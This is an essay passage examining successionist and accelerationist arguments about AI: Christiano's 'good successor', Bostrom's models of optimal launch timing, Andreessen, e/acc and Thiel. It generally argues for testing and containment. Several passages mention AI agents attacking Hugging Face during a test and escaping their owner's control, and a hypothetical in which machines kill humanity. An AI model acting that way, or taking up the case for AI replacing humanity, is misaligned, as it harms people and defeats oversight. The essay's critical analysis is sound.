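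A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* defends replacing humanity by comparing it to improving a forest. He thinks any forest on Earth could be made better, and he would happily replace many poor forests with a magnificent one. He rejects maximising a single quantity, such as entropy or intelligence, and mentions replacing every human with a copy of the model Claude 3 Opus as an example of a successionism that maximises nothing. But he says he wouldn't replace all the forests, because variety has value, and eight billion copies of one model would have much less variety than eight billion people. People can also object to being replaced, which forests can't.

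### Whether anyone would be there

Bostrom's fear of a "Disneyland without children" directly challenges the second premise, because replacement by machines that feel nothing would still be extinction, however advanced the machines were. Shapiro, a former successionist, still accepts in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that nothing about the human body makes it physically special. He is right that people have no guarantee of staying ahead of machines, but greater ability, such as a crane's ability to lift more than a person, doesn't make a machine matter more.

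Scientists disagree about which machines could be conscious. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system is physically wired, and an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. According to global workspace theory, a mind becomes conscious of information by broadcasting it to all its parts, which a suitable program might do. If Tononi is right, machines running on today's kind of chips could fill the galaxy with art and science that nobody enjoyed. Asking machines whether they are conscious wouldn't settle the question, because a company can train a chatbot to claim feelings or to deny them.

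*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes the best case for the other side. It argues that AIs which don't share human preferences may well be conscious, and might even be more conscious than people. Suppose a new kind of machine has a 70 per cent chance of being conscious, and a future full of conscious machines would be worth twice as much as a human one. Replacing humanity would then have an expected value of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 human futures, and someone who cared only about total value would accept the replacement.

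But suppose that person could first find out whether the machines were conscious, and keep humanity if they weren't. The expected value would rise to (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) = 1.7. The knowledge is worth three-tenths of the human future even to someone this willing to gamble. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, which is a reason to do more research rather than to hurry.

### How small the target is

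A successor also needs goals that lead to a good future. In "Value Is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argues that many different things make a future worth having, and that leaving out just one could ruin it. His example is boredom. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. If he is right, very few sets of goals lead to a good future, and a machine to which nobody deliberately gave such goals would almost certainly lack them.

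*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that people are picturing a stereotype, the paperclip maximiser, when they assume that an AI would have alien or random preferences without extraordinary efforts at alignment. Today's language models give this reply some support, because they pick up many human concerns from the human writing they learn from. But Sutton expects future AI to learn from its own experience instead of human data, which he thinks will make it much more powerful. Machines that learned this way would also inherit less from us, which would weaken the case for calling them our heirs.

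The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found a different weakness in Yudkowsky's argument in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). If small differences in values ruin the future, people should fear each other as well as machines. Two neighbours who agree about most things today might come to want very different futures if each had unlimited power and a thousand years to think. So either a wider range of values would lead to a good future than Yudkowsky suggests, or hardly any human could safely rule the future either. But human brains resemble each other far more than they resemble a computer, so machines are still the greater risk.

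### Christiano's good successor

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, took successionism seriously in "When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?" (2018). He observed that many people think of AIs as our children and expect them to spread through the universe making strange art. He thought it just as accurate to compare them to companies, such as an automated PepsiCo that might spread through the universe doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit.

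*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* draws a distinction that successionists often miss. An AI might deserve moral concern because it can suffer, but that doesn't imply that its preferences would lead to a good future if it were in charge. A tyrant can suffer too, and doctors should treat him when he is ill, but nobody should give him an army. Christiano worried that compassionate people would start by arguing for kindness to AI and end up arguing for AI rule without noticing. A company could make this much worse by building a machine that seemed more human than humans do, so that anyone who doubted it looked heartless.

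He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. On a scale where extinction scores 0 and an aligned future scores 100, a good successor must therefore score more than 90. He thought some unaligned AIs might qualify, particularly beings that had evolved in a simulated world much as we did in ours. He was very unsure about unaligned AI in general. When he forced himself to guess, he said it would recover about 25 per cent of the value that people would otherwise lose, and that more thought might move this figure to 0 or above 90.

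There is a case for safeguards even if the high figure is right. Suppose six months of tests would raise the chance of an aligned AI from 50 to 60 per cent, and aligned futures score 100. The tests would add 10 points to the expected score if unaligned futures score 0, 7.5 if they score 25, and 1 if they score 90. Christiano also considered only how the machines would use the rest of the universe, not what would happen to people on Earth. Anyone who values the lives of people now alive has a further reason to test.

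He concluded that people should strongly prefer an aligned AI even if they could build an unaligned one that was probably good. With an aligned AI, humanity could think for as long as it liked and still hand over the universe later, but it could not take the universe back from a successor that turned out badly.

### What the charge of speciesism proves

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 to protest against experiments on animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Singer argued that if a pig and a person feel the same amount of pain, the pig's pain matters just as much. He wanted people to stop hurting animals, and it would be strange to read his argument as permission for animals to kill people, or as a claim that people who flee a dangerous animal are bigots.

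If the third premise is true, and a conscious machine matters as much as a person with similar experiences, people would have no right to torture the machine or delete it for fun, and it would have no right to kill them. To justify replacing humanity, a successionist has to claim that machines matter so much more than people that their interests override ours. Even that may not be enough, since most people who think that humans matter more than mice would still object to exterminating every mouse.

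Some philosophers reject the charge. Bernard Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who come to Earth and conclude, after careful thought, that everyone would be better off without us. He thought the right response to a human who argued that we should accept this would be to ask, "Whose side are you on?" He believed that loyalty to humanity needs no justification from a cosmic point of view. A critic can reply that racists also ask whose side people are on. But someone can reject racism because other people have the same claim to live as he has, without concluding that he ought to die for them.

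Sutton makes a more practical complaint about control. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing. Hardly any would, but a child can't copy itself a million times overnight, and we do restrain dangerous adults. When an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Perhaps there isn't, but murder is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and preserving the victim's DNA would not make up for it.

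He has a better point about slavery. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AIs that deserve moral concern, it will be extremely hard to protect humanity from them without mistreating them. A laboratory that tests, confines and retrains a conscious machine may be wronging it. But the wrong begins when the laboratory creates a being it can neither trust nor decently restrain, and releasing it untested only shifts the danger to everyone else. The safest way to avoid both problems is not to build such machines until people know how to live with them.

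Carlsmith also wants people to be gentle with AIs, but he tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who spent his summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and loved them, until one of them killed and ate him. Robin Hanson has argued that the fear of AI is basically a fear of anyone different. Carlsmith replies that people get along with others whose values are very different, provided that nobody kills or robs anyone, and that they fear a hostile AI because it might kill them. He thinks a machine could have very strange tastes and still be a good neighbour. He also thinks that people who seized permanent control of the future because they trusted only their own values would be doing much of what they fear from the machine.

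### Nobody has agreed to this

Sutton told Patel that it is rather aggressive for anyone to insist that the future must go the way they want. He thinks people should concentrate on their own families and goals. But this is a better argument against building a superintelligence than against restraining one. A laboratory that starts a succession decides the future for eight billion people, including those who would rather concentrate on their families. A law that requires tests changes little for most people.

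A successionist could answer that nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution either, and that no child consents to being born. Both points are true, but people who disliked factories could form unions, pass laws and vote for someone else, while the dead can't object. A birth also doesn't require anyone to die. A majority vote wouldn't solve this, because voters who accept the risk for themselves have no right to give up the lives of those who voted no.

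Succession might happen without any killing. If people chose to have fewer children and left more and more work to machines, humanity could die out over several centuries. This would be much closer to what Sutton calls voluntary. But the choice might still not be free if every company, army and family that kept people in charge lost out to those that didn't.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a meeting with a resigned successionist who builds AI at a large laboratory. He told Teslo that nobody could now stop superintelligence and that people would permanently lose power to an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he feared even more that everyone might die. Even if he is right, safeguards could affect which AI takes over, and Sutton's own argument allows for bad successors.

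### Torres on extinction

Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word "successionism" spares too many people from criticism, because a much larger group in Silicon Valley also wants something else to replace our species. Many in this group reject successionism because they want the new beings to be transformed versions of themselves. They hope an aligned superintelligence will let them merge with machines or upload their minds. Torres calls this outlook pro-extinctionist too, because biological humanity would still disappear.

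*The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, an article in The Nation, quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave humanity two options. It could be the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or it could work out how to merge with the machines. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation article asks who would own the computers that run uploaded minds, and doubts that the rich would let everyone in.

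Torres is right that the promise to prevent human extinction is ambiguous. People in this group sometimes count posthuman descendants as human, so they could keep the promise even if everyone with a body died. But the label also covers people who want very different things. A woman who wants to upload her own mind at ninety, for example, isn't proposing that her neighbours die. The most important question is whether people who want to stay as they are could do so safely. A merger that left them poor and defenceless would fail that test even if nobody meant them harm.

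### A happy civilisation with a murder in its past

In one hypothetical case, a civilisation of machines lives throughout the solar system in the year 2200. Its members are conscious, happy and kind to each other, and they exist because their predecessors painlessly killed every human being one night in 2050.

An unconditional successionist has to approve, and would approve just as much if the machines felt nothing. A resigned successionist would say that something like this was bound to happen. But even if machines were certain to overtake people, they need not have killed them, so resignation doesn't excuse the killings that night. A conditional successionist's verdict depends on the standard the machines have to meet. They pass if it covers only consciousness and happiness, but their founders fail badly if it includes how they treat others.

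The case is difficult partly because it calls for two separate judgements. Many people today live happily on land their ancestors took by massacre. Hardly anyone thinks they should die for it, and we can be glad they exist, but the massacres were still crimes and anyone who could have prevented them should have done so. In the same way, a visitor in 2200 would have no reason to harm the machines, even though anyone who saw the plan in 2049 would have had strong reason to stop it.

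Someone who only adds up happiness could justify killing a few billion people for the sake of trillions of happy machines only if the machines had to kill them in order to exist. Bostrom discusses a similar trade in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he imagines using almost the whole accessible universe to produce pleasure while keeping the Milky Way for humanity. About a hundred billion other galaxies would be left, so sparing humanity would reduce the pleasure produced by roughly one part in a hundred billion. The machines in the example could likewise have left people the Earth and lost almost nothing.

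A defender of the machines could answer that they killed in self-defence, because frightened people would have switched them off. If so, people and machines needed a way to trust each other before either had to strike first, and a laboratory that skipped its tests would have lost the best chance of finding one. Most legal systems also bar a murderer from inheriting from his victim, however well he would have spent the money, and anyone who calls machines our rightful successors should be willing to apply the same rule to them.

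### A standard needs a test

A conditional successionist can reasonably oppose some safeguards. If a machine were wiser and kinder than people, it would be hard to justify making it obey us forever. But this objection doesn't apply to tests, containment and pauses, which people would need to find out whether the machine was wise and kind.

Suppose Faggella were advising the directors who have to decide tonight whether to switch on their new system. By his own standard, he would have to ask whether it is conscious, whether it will keep developing or settle into endless repetition, and whether its goals will survive when it redesigns itself. Nobody can answer any of these questions now, and the six months the safety team asked for would probably be far too short, so he would have to ask for longer.

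Someone concerned with the next billion years also has time to wait. A century of tests would take up one ten-millionth of that future, and if humanity turned out to have been too cautious, it could still hand over to its successor afterward.

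## The argument that delay costs lives

The simplest argument for building powerful AI quickly is that it could save people who are alive today. A person with pancreatic cancer can't wait a century for a machine to pass its tests, even if someone who cares about the next billion years can. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of capitalism or thermodynamics, and even people who would hate to see machines replace humanity can accept it.

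Andreessen (2023) makes the argument most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he says that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI would have saved "is a form of murder". He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and AI could achieve together, and that AI could also prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He had already called the development of AI a moral obligation in "Why AI Will Save the World", which his firm a16z published in June 2023. The manifesto lists Land among its "patron saints", but Andreessen insists that machines work for people, the opposite of what Land hopes for.

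His argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI would prevent many deaths.
2. Slowing AI down postpones this.
3. The danger from AI is small or imaginary.
4. So slowing AI down is wrong.

Medicine offers good precedents for the first two premises. American regulators approved several beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, years after European regulators did, and some patients died whom the drugs would have saved. The victims of such delays are hard to see because their families may never learn that a helpful drug existed, whereas patients harmed by a bad drug can sue.

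However, anyone who counts deaths from delay also has to count deaths from haste. American regulators refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in about 10,000 babies elsewhere. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* objects that Andreessen doesn't use the word "murder" for deaths caused by a lack of oversight.

Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and hardly anyone was. Even the pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter would not have affected AlphaFold. The only lives lost to such a pause would be those that more specialised AI couldn't save in the meantime.

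### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.1 billion people die each year, or 0.74 per cent. If a superintelligence would end all those deaths as soon as it was switched on, 60 million people would die because of a year's delay. If it killed everyone, 8.1 billion would die. For people now alive, a year's delay is therefore worth it only if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by more than 0.74 percentage points. Lowering that chance from 10 per cent to 9 would save 81 million lives on average, more than the 60 million lost to the delay. Lowering it from 10 per cent to 9.5 would save only about 40 million.

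For the directors whose safety team wants six months of tests, the threshold is half as high, so the tests must lower the risk by 0.37 percentage points. Lowering it from 2 per cent to 1.9 could satisfy someone who cared only about the survival of civilisation, but 30 million people would die because of the delay, and the tests would save an expected 8 million. If the risk is already below 0.37 per cent, no test can lower it by enough. Andreessen's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his third premise.

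The threshold changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths | 0.74 |
| As above, but a 20 per cent risk remains after the delay | 0.59 |
| AI would prevent only a third of deaths | 0.25 |
| AI would give each person it saved 10 more years, and a catastrophe would cost each person 40 | 0.19 |
| AI would let everyone live about 1,400 years | 0.67 |
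| AI would end all deaths, and future generations together count as much as people now alive | 0.37 |
| A future of a billion years counts in full | 0.0000001 |

A high remaining risk lowers the threshold because AI saves the sick only if the launch goes well. Counting years of life instead of lives also lowers it if AI cures diseases but not ageing, because most people who die are old and would gain relatively few years. If AI also cured ageing, an 80-year-old who died during the delay would lose as many years as a child, and the threshold would rise back to nearly 0.74. It would stay just below 0.74 because people who never aged could still die in accidents.

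For someone who considers only their own survival, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than their own chance of dying that year. That chance is about 0.07 per cent for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and about 5 per cent for an American of 80. It therefore matters who makes the decision, because a one-point reduction in risk would justify a year's delay for the 20-year-old but not for the 80-year-old. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept even more.

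### When future generations count

Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) begins with a seemingly overwhelming case for speed. The stars are giving off energy that could support vast numbers of happy people. On one of his more cautious estimates, humanity loses about a hundred trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling our part of the universe.

He nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay only makes a very long future start slightly later, while extinction removes all of it. If the future could last a billion years, a year's delay wastes only a billionth of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years.

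This result depends on giving people who don't yet exist the same weight as people who do. Many philosophers reject that, because nobody is worse off for never having been born. But someone can give future generations much less weight and still favor caution. If future people together count ten times as much as the people now alive, the threshold for a year's delay is about 0.07 percentage points.

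### The patient with heart disease

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returns to the question and considers only people who are already alive, a view that philosophers call person-affecting. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because somebody who declines to play roulette is safe, while 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

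His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

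The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should launch now rather than next year. It is also based on average lifespan. At a risk of 96 per cent, everyone would almost certainly die, but people would live so long in the rare case of success that the average would still rise. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately.

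He then lets safety research reduce the risk over time and asks how long people should wait. These are some of his results:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now: 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | Launch now | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

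Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting gains little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

These results are sensitive to the death rate. In this model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and k is the speed at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent, because he treats the death rate as constant throughout life. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, k is about 0.105 and p comes to nearly 19 per cent, so a laboratory that starts at 20 per cent waits only eight months.

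But Bostrom's tables make haste look better than it is, because the share of people who actually die each year is 0.74 per cent, less than a third of his figure. With that rate, p falls to about 6 per cent and the wait grows from eight months to eleven and a half years. This overcorrects somewhat, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The difference is also smaller in a later version, where Bostrom assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good and that people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. There the wait grows from nothing to about two and a half years.

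### Objections to leaving out the future

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper as an argument that superintelligence is worth pursuing for its health benefits even if it might cause human extinction. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called it an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the person-affecting view determined the answer in advance. He argued that almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone now alive would live happily. Most people seem to want humanity to continue, but a defender of the paper replied that they don't act as if they want it very much. The defender said that people are having fewer and fewer children and did not rate extinction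 as uniquely bad when researchers asked them directly.

That defence doesn't fully answer the objection, because people alive now can want humanity to outlast them, and a view that considers their interests should count that one too. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their children and parents, which he thinks might roughly cancel out. In what appears to be his own reply on LessWrong, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. The paper is best read as working out what follows if only existing people count, and many people who say we must hurry to build AI to cure the sick do reason from that premise.

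### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Even on that view, Bostrom advises the directors to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that they should get to a very capable system quickly, then pause before deploying it widely rather than skip their tests. He expects safety work to go fastest just after that system exists, because researchers can learn far more from it than from its weaker predecessors.

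In one of his scenarios, the system is ready today. Research reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, more than twice what the safety team asked for. If it starts at 5 per cent, the best pause is 3.6 months, and at 1 per cent the directors should launch now.

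The directors don't know the risk, though, so Bostrom also models a laboratory that has to estimate it by testing. The laboratory starts with seven possible levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. A system with a 20 per cent risk fails each test 20 per cent of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety. In the scenario where the system is ready today, the average wait under the best policy is 1.4 years even if the true risk is only 1 per cent, because the laboratory needs that long to become confident that the risk is low. Testing improves the expected result in all eight of his scenarios. In one, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, since good results let the laboratory launch earlier. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

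He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. It might move the work to the military or to less careful countries. Chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. He is more favorable to a leading company that gives up some of its lead to take precautions, as the directors would if they agreed to the six months, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up.

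Racing to build powerful AI and slowing down only at the end may leave nobody able to slow down. Bostrom thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead, and the temptation to rush is greatest when developers are close to finishing. The plan also assumes that a finished system is harmless while people study it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided to release them.

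Many safeguards also cause little or no delay. A laboratory can hire more safety researchers, monitor its systems and strengthen its containment while development continues, so the number of people who die each year is no reason to skip these measures.

Andreessen's favourite example, nuclear power, supports the same point. He blames the Precautionary Principle, the rule that people should avoid possible dangers even without proof, for holding nuclear power back. He has a case, because coal has killed hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity. But nuclear power's safety record comes mostly from reactors with containment buildings, trained operators and inspectors, while the Chernobyl reactor had no full containment building.

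### Whether the danger is imaginary

Bostrom thinks the danger is real but that some risk is worth taking, while Andreessen mostly denies that the danger exists. In the a16z essay, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that billions of years of evolution have prepared animals to fight for survival, but AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, it has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone "because it's not alive", and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Yarvin also expects people to stay in control, but mainly because he thinks intelligence has limits.

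Andreessen is right that a machine need not have an animal's fear of death or love of fighting, but it can have a goal, in the sense that matters here, without being alive. A chess program will sacrifice a queen to win, and a player who expects it to do nothing because it has no desires will lose. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, by another technology investor, complains that Andreessen offers only one sentence on the question, the one about being alive.

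An AI could also kill people without wanting them dead. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Similarly, builders who drain a marsh kill frogs without having anything against them. This answers the claim that AIs would need a motive for murder, though it doesn't prove that they will become powerful enough to kill people this way.

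The claim that people control AI was more plausible when Andreessen made it. In early 2023 chatbots could do little except talk, and the economist Noah Smith argued that they could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it or teaching them how. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, three years later, he still thinks he was probably right about those systems, but he is much more worried about a catastrophe. The owner of the agents that broke into Hugging Face lost control of them for a while, whether or not the agents wanted anything.

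A better defence of the third premise is that such disasters would fall far short of killing everyone. Gil argues in *AI safety technology vs species threats* that humanity could survive even an AI that gathered money and manipulated society, as long as it remained a digital tool, because people could shut down every data centre. That option would make a total catastrophe less likely, but it would require governments to act together and quickly, and it would become harder as people came to depend on AI.

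Andreessen also asks what would falsify the fear of AI, and how anyone would know they were entering a danger zone. These are good questions, and answering them is a safety team's job. Researchers have begun to do so with experiments, such as those on models trained to write insecure code. Nobody has tested the claim that a superintelligence would stay under control either. Anyone who thinks the risk cannot be measured has no grounds for believing it is below 0.37 per cent.

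He adds that the fear of AI has become an apocalyptic cult, and that some of its experts are paid to be afraid. Even if this is true, it is not evidence about the directors' machine, and investors in AI also have a financial incentive to be hopeful.

Andreessen does accept one risk from AI itself, which is misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states. He would rely on existing laws and on using AI for defence. The laws may work for fraud, but they are little use against someone who releases a deadly virus and doesn't mind dying. AI might help design a vaccine, but people would still need time to make and distribute it. His greatest fear is that China will dominate AI, which is a reason to stay ahead but not to launch an untested system.

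The most serious problem is that his first and third premises conflict. The more AI can do, the more lives it could save, but the less it resembles a toaster. Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", in which case a serious fault in it could do harm almost anywhere. He could answer that people can get the cures without the danger by building powerful tools that analyse proteins and design drugs but never act on their own. That may well be possible, but laboratories could then build those tools at full speed while testing the more dangerous systems for as long as necessary, and delaying those systems would cause far fewer deaths than he claims.

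## The argument that safeguards concentrate power

If laboratories may build medical tools at full speed but must test more dangerous systems first, someone has to decide which systems are dangerous. Some accelerationists fear whoever makes that decision more than they fear AI. They argue that an authority able to stop every unsafe AI project on Earth could stop anything else too. The founders of effective accelerationism make this argument mostly in engineering terms, and Peter Thiel makes it in Christian ones.

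### What a planner can't see

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord treat regulation as a problem of control. A regulator sees only part of what is happening, and reports lose accuracy as they pass up a hierarchy. The regulator must also reason with a model simple enough for people to understand, which may predict the first effect of a new rule, and perhaps the second, but not later ones. Verdon and Bayeslord think even total surveillance wouldn't help, because society is too chaotic to steer with human concepts. They add that planners tend to make society more uniform, which makes it easier to control but less able to adapt, and that corruption at the top damages everything below.

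History supports much of this. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, the state took its share of grain based on their reports, and tens of millions of people starved. In the Soviet Union, Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics with Stalin's support, so Soviet biologists had to reject it too, some of them for decades, while geneticists in other countries continued their work.

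But those governments were trying to run farming and science in detail, and most safeguards require much less. A government can ban lead in petrol without a model of the whole economy. Hayek, whose case against planning resembles this one, accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government could ban poisonous substances and limit working hours without harming competition. Precautions can also work in chaotic systems, as roofs protect people from weather they can't forecast a month ahead.

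If nobody can foresee the effects of a new regulation, that is also a reason not to rush AI development, because the effects of a superintelligence would be at least as hard to foresee and would probably disrupt society far more. A large AI company is also a hierarchy, and its directors rely on reports from subordinates just as government ministers do.

### Fisher's theorem

Verdon and Bayeslord support their case for variety with a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. As they put it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness means success in reproducing, and variance measures how widely the population's members differ.

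A simple version is easy to check. Suppose a population contains several types, and type i makes up a share pᵢ and grows at a constant rate fᵢ. If f̄ is the average growth rate, types that grow faster than average gain share:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The average therefore rises at the rate

df̄/dt = Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

and the right side is the variance. If half of an industry grows by 10 per cent a year and the other half doesn't grow, the average is 5 per cent, the variance is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the average starts to rise by a quarter of a percentage point a year. If every firm grows by 5 per cent, the variance is zero and the average stays where it is.

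However, this process uses up the variety that drives it. In less than fifty years the faster half makes up 99 per cent of the industry, and by then the average has almost stopped rising. Unless new kinds of firm keep appearing, competition removes variety as surely as a planner does. A regulator who stops the largest firm from driving out newcomers might even preserve variety.

Fisher's own theorem is also narrower than the version in the notes. It concerns additive genetic variance, the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes added together. In parts of Africa, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease and people with none lack that protection. Children therefore differ greatly in their chances of survival, but once the gene's frequency has stabilized, none of that variance is additive. Average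 survival doesn't rise, because parents with one copy can't reliably pass that combination on.

In 1972 the geneticist George Price showed that Fisher had counted only the change that selection causes directly, with the environment, including competitors, held fixed. Trees compete for light by growing taller, and taller trees win in each generation, but the forest as a whole gets no more sunlight.

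Even where average fitness rises, people may not benefit. A tumour with more varied cells is more likely to contain some that survive chemotherapy, and those cells then take over. For an AI, fitness would mean attracting money and computing power and getting people to run more copies of it. So if the theorem applies to AI at all, it suggests that a varied population of AIs would quickly get better at spreading. Wheat is useful to us because farmers choose which plants reproduce, and choosing which AIs get copied in a similar way would be a safeguard.

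### Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel, who invested in Yarvin's company, gave four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025 about the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ whose rule precedes the end of the world. The organisers asked the audience to keep the lectures private, but recordings leaked. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found them surprisingly libertarian, with warnings against government overreach and a one-world state.

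Au-Yeung (2025), who covered the series for the Wall Street Journal, describes the sequence Thiel expects. People come to fear nuclear war, environmental disaster, engineered diseases and killer robots guided by AI. As they approach a final battle, a world government forms and promises peace and safety. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale quotes Thiel's earlier remark that the Antichrist would take over by talking "about Armageddon nonstop". According to The Week's *Religion*, Thiel called critics of technology and AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

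He had worked on the idea for some time. In an earlier interview for the Hoover Institution, he drew on Cardinal Newman and on fiction by Robert Hugh Benson and Vladimir Solovyov. In Solovyov's story, from 1900, the Antichrist is a brilliant philanthropist who writes a popular book about universal peace and becomes ruler of the world.

A secular version doesn't need the Bible. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian states have tended to soften partly because their people and leaders could see freer and richer countries next door. A world state would have no neighbours, so it might last for a very long time, and Caplan suggested that permanent totalitarianism could be worse than extinction. Land's objection to universal institutions is similar. He values exit above everything else in politics, and nobody can leave a world government. (Nobody could leave a solar system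 that Pythia had turned into computing machinery either, so people who want exit for the sake of human freedom shouldn't want Pythia.)

Fortune (2026) reports that Thiel has since put the argument into print, and objects that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Arc reads the lectures similarly. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, whose software helps governments analyse data about people, so it is odd for him to warn of an all-seeing state. None of this proves him wrong. But if talking about a catastrophe makes someone a suspect, then so is anyone who warns of a real one, such as an honest engineer who finds a fault in a reactor.

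Thiel's step from fear of AI to world government is doubtful. The writer Robert Wright, who also worries about concentrating power over AI at home, argues in an interview with Lawfare for "global governance" instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites in most countries and has no army, taxes or police. Thiel could reply that North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and built a bomb, so frightened people will demand something stronger. An agreement on AI might indeed need more intrusive inspection than the agency carries out, but it wouldn't need a single government for everything.

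### Competition with one winner

An unrestrained AI market could also put one organisation in charge. Unchained reports Vitalik Buterin's objection to e/acc that many markets are natural monopolies, where one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. AI may be one of them, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 500 million customers must recover $20 from each, while a company with 50 million must recover $200.

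So far several AI companies have stayed within months of each other, which is evidence against a monopoly. An intelligence explosion could change that. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every week, the same lead is 26 doublings, which makes the leader about 67 million times as capable.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin also reverses the Chinese saying that heaven is high and the emperor is far away. With AI, he writes, "the sky is near, the emperor is everywhere". Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks who might refuse an order, but in a free market a ruler could buy machines to replace them. So anyone who fears tyranny has reason to worry about unrestrained AI as well as its regulators.

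Verdon and Bayeslord would rather have many competing systems, so that none can dominate. Competition might prevent any one system from dominating and still be terrible for people. In the late eighteenth century, the rival powers Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance between them by dividing up Poland until none of it was left. Hundreds of AI agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face rather than checking one another. Rivalry between powerful AIs can protect people only if someone has built at least one of the strong ones to care about people or need something from them.

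### Bostrom's urn

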